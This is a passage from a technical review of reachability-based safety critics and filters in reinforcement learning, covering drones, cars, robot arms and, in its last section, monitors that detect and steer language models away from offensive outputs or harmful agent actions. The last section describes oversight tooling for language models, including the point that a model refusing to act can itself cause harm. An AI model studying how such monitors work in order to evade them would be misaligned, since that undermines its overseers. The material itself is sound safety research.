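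Their hardest test was a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables that had to fly through a gate within tight speed limits.

| Method | Share of states called safe | False-safe rate | Verified volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 3.7% | 0.14% | 3.65% |
| Equation-based neural solver | 2.1% | 1.95% | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 67.7% | 67.7% | 0 |

The safe share is small because gravity makes most random starts break the limit on vertical speed. The adversarial method classified two thirds of the space as safe, but its policy failed from every sampled start.

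Feng and colleagues attribute their result to the order of training. The network learns the last window of time first, where the value is h, and then works backwards one window at a time. To find the best action, the algorithm tries the highest and lowest setting of each control and compares the values of the resulting states. It corrects the network with simulated runs, giving extra weight to false-safe errors, before freezing each window and using it as the target for the preceding one.

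The next test of the method used a simulated racing car whose critic receives a 128 by 128 pixel map of the surrounding track. A filter based on this critic prevented all collisions in 50 trials, on both training tracks and new ones, while the unfiltered controller crashed in about half. With no collisions in 50 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is 5.8% per trial, which is far too high for a road vehicle. A small physical car with the filter then completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, at up to 1.5 m/s. Without the filter, it crashed three times in the first lap.

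### Proving a property of the network

A statistical test always allows some failures. A formal proof has to establish two conditions for every state s with V(s) ≤ 0, where V is the learned function and π the safe policy:

- h(s) ≤ 0, so the state satisfies the constraint.
- V(f(s, π(s))) ≤ 0, so the next state is also in the set.

Together they imply that the agent stays safe forever. V could differ from V_h* almost everywhere and still pass, as long as its accepted set is control invariant.

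Sampling cannot prove a claim about every state, so a verification program divides the state space into small boxes and bounds the network's output over each one. If the upper bound on the next value is at most zero, the whole box passes; otherwise, the program splits it and tries again. With 100 boxes per dimension, a system with ten state variables has 10^20 boxes. Practical verifiers split only where necessary, but Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) note in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that constructing and verifying such functions scales poorly with dimension and often gives overly cautious results.

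### A proved backup at run time

Yun and colleagues avoid verifying the network. Their method, PS2-RL, assumes known, deterministic equations of motion and has four parts:

1. An engineer certifies a small base set around an equilibrium, where a simple linear controller keeps the system safe for ever.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a backup policy to reach the base set quickly without a violation.
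3. At each step, the agent simulates the backup policy from its current state for a fixed time. If the simulated path satisfies the constraint and ends in the base set, the current state is safe.
4. A small optimisation problem finds the action closest to the task policy's proposal that keeps such a path available.

A permitted action always exists, because the backup policy's own action qualifies. The backup policy needs no certificate. If training goes badly, the policy reaches the base set from fewer states. This restricts where the agent can go, so errors in the network reduce reward instead of causing violations.

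The experiments compared the learned backup with one based on a formula. In the first task, a vehicle had to follow a winding reference path that left the permitted lane. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling. Each method was trained with ten random seeds and tested for 1,000 episodes per seed.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: lateral error | Loop: safe episodes | Loop: position error |
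|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, formula backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Lagrangian method | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

The learned backup halved the error because it could recover from more states. Near the ceiling, it brought the quadrotor back from 69% of the tested states, compared with 36% for the formula. In the lane task, with a longer simulation time, the learned safe set covered 98.18% of the grid solution at one speed, so the proof excluded almost none of the feasible set in that small problem.

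When Yun and colleagues also removed the safety layer from the trained quadrotor, it violated the constraint in every episode. Adding the layer only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41 to 45% worse. This is consistent with the separation theorem, which implies that the task policy should be trained with the filter it will use.

The proof covers the model's equations, so it applies to a real quadrotor only as far as those equations describe the quadrotor. It doesn't account for wind or an incorrect value for the mass. The agent must also start in a state from which the backup works. Where no such model exists, designers still depend on the critic and on tests.

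### Emergency avoidance on a slippery road

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* applies a learned critic to a production car. Five professional drivers performed more than 300 manoeuvres to avoid an obstacle. After the researchers added mirrored and shifted copies, the data contained about 4.4 million transitions, and 35% of the trajectories ended in a collision.

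The constraint function is a smooth maximum of two terms. One measures the overlap between the rectangles representing the car and the obstacle, and the other measures how close the car is to spinning. The smooth maximum is never below the larger term, so the approximation is conservative.

Once the critic has learned V_h from these data, the driving policy trains in a simulator under a CMDP budget. The cost is zero while V_h is at most zero and rises to one for positive V_h. This brings back a limit on average cost, but the car now incurs a cost as soon as a collision becomes unavoidable, instead of when it happens.

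In simulation, all ten training runs avoided the obstacle and returned to the lane. When the cost used the present value of h instead of V_h, all ten still avoided the obstacle, but only seven completed the manoeuvre. Looking ahead with V_h therefore mainly improved the recovery after avoidance. Ten collision-free runs are weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%.

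The real car approached the obstacle at about 15 m/s on a surface with roughly a third of normal grip, with electronic stability control switched off. The researchers compared one run with a conventional planner's run.

| Measurement | Learned policy | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Peak sideways speed | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Peak rotation rate | 15.5°/s | 32.1°/s |
| Peak steering angle | 5.0° | 11.3° |
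| Highest V_h | −0.031 | −0.022 |

The first three rows are physical measurements, and the learned policy did clearly better on them. The last row is weaker evidence because the critic that guided the policy also produced the score. The comparison shows that the policy can work on a real car, but one run isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

### Critics that learn from camera images

When a robot arm must not spill a drink, there is no simple formula for the constraint function h, and the camera images have far too many pixels to serve as a conventional state. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) moved the whole calculation into a world model, a learned simulator. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a second network predicts the next z after an action.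 The constraint function h(z) is a classifier trained on images labeled for failure, and the safety critic is trained on trajectories that the world model generates.

The classifier and the world model each add a source of error to the critic's own. If the classifier misses a kind of failure, even the exact V_h* for that classifier rates it as safe. If the world model predicts a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, the critic learns that the action is safe.

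Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show the second error with a simulated car. They trained the world model on 1,500 trajectories and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Two earlier safeguards failed to notice:

- Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train several prediction networks and treat a state as unsafe if their predictions disagree. In the slippery zone the networks agreed with each other and were all wrong.
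- Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold when the critic's estimate differs from its own training target. Both numbers came from the same faulty model, so they stayed consistent until the car crashed.

At each step, Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. Recent distances set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the highest V_h in the ball. When the car entered the slippery zone, the distance jumped, the ball grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

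An adaptive form of conformal prediction sets the radius. It aims for a fixed share α of steps on which the distance exceeds the radius, and after each step it updates a working level,

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the distance exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A lower level gives a larger radius. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. Over T steps, the share of misses is then within 17/T of 20%, whatever the data.

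This guarantee is weak for short tasks. Over 100 steps, it allows the prediction error to exceed the radius on up to 37% of them. The filter also caps the radius, which allows another 10 percentage points on most trajectories with the settings of the simulated arm experiment. More importantly, the bound applies to prediction errors and does not directly limit how often the robot fails. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

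In one test, a real robot arm replayed recorded attempts to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Four methods each ran on 20 successful and 20 failed recordings under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all the filters rescued many failed attempts. When the images arrived ten steps late, the new method rescued about twice as many as the best alternative. It took 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, but was still fast enough for the arm.

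The safeguard based on disagreement did better in some other tests. It also handled a sudden jerk of the dustpan well, and it had the fewest failures in a simulated shelf-stacking task with a mismatched world model. But in the shelf-stacking task it often stopped the arm before it finished, because it classified so many states as unfamiliar.

### One critic for many constraints or robots

A filter for one constraint is of limited use to a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) gave the critic its constraint as text, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box. In a task where an arm moved a block past several objects, the filter reduced collisions with the named object from 76% to 46% of 50 test scenes, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. The collision rate was also 46% when the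 filter used exact object positions instead of images, so poor vision is not the main problem in this task.

The filter responded to the text. In a test with two objects, the arm touched the permitted one in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. With objects absent from the critic's training, the arm touched the forbidden one in 52% of runs.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could supply h. They ran eleven models on 250 images of failures and 250 of safe scenes. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly labelled 95% of the safe scenes but only 56% of the failures. Two models labelled every scene safe. Newer models may do better, but a critic trained on any of these labels would have a large false-safe rate, so the researchers computed h from distances in the simulator for their own experiments.

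In *CrossSafe* (2026), the same three researchers trained one critic for several robots. The critic represents a robot as a sequence of links, each with its position, speed and surroundings, so it can handle arms with different numbers of joints. They used five two-armed robots and five tasks, and trained on four robots at a time, leaving out a different one each time. The filter reduced the average collision rate from 64% to 40% on the training robots and to 50% on the left-out robots. On one of the five left-out robots, the collision rate rose from 52% to 56%.

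These collision rates are much too high for use near people. The filter's settings, which include a discount factor of 0.9 at 25 steps per second and no safety margin, may be part of the cause. The results show that some knowledge about avoiding obstacles transfers between robots, but a filter for a new robot still needs its own tests.

### Language models as dynamical systems

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences the next. Two papers use this step-by-step process to apply the safety value function to language models. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies it to the numbers inside the model. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents whose text leads to actions in the world.

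| | Karnik and Bansal | Pandya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State | The model's internal representation of the latest token, at layer 20 | An encoding of the recent text observations and actions |
| Action | A small vector added to that representation | The text that the agent writes, such as a steering command |
| Failure | A classifier rates the text as offensive | A harmful outcome, such as a collision or a bank balance below living costs |

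Karnik and Bansal define h as the classifier's probability minus one half and use the discounted safety Bellman equation to learn V_h for the model's normal behaviour. When V_h rises above a threshold, the filter tries small random changes to the internal representation and applies the one with the lowest value.

For Llama2-7b, the critic flagged 98.5% of the completions that became offensive (a false-safe rate of 1.5%) and 25% of the harmless ones. If 14% of completions are offensive, as they were for this model on one test set, about 60% of the alarms are false. Across five models, steering made 54% to 85% of the offensive completions inoffensive, but it also made the replies less closely related to the prompts. The classifier that defined failure in training also scored the results, so the results do not show whether people would find the new text acceptable. The tests did not cover other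 harms, such as false information.

Pandya and colleagues define failure by the effects of a language model's output in the world, because harmless-looking text can cause harm. Refusing to answer can also cause harm, for example if an agent stops steering a car. Their filter therefore replaces a dangerous output with one from a second language model, trained with reinforcement learning to avoid failure. In simulated driving, online shopping and advice to drivers, the filter detected danger more accurately than filters that classify text, without reducing task performance.

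The theory fits less well here than for a car. A text description can leave out facts that determine whether a state is feasible, so two situations with different true values may give the critic the same input. The recursion also averages over random outcomes, as it did in the example where averaging hid the risk to the robot at the ledge.
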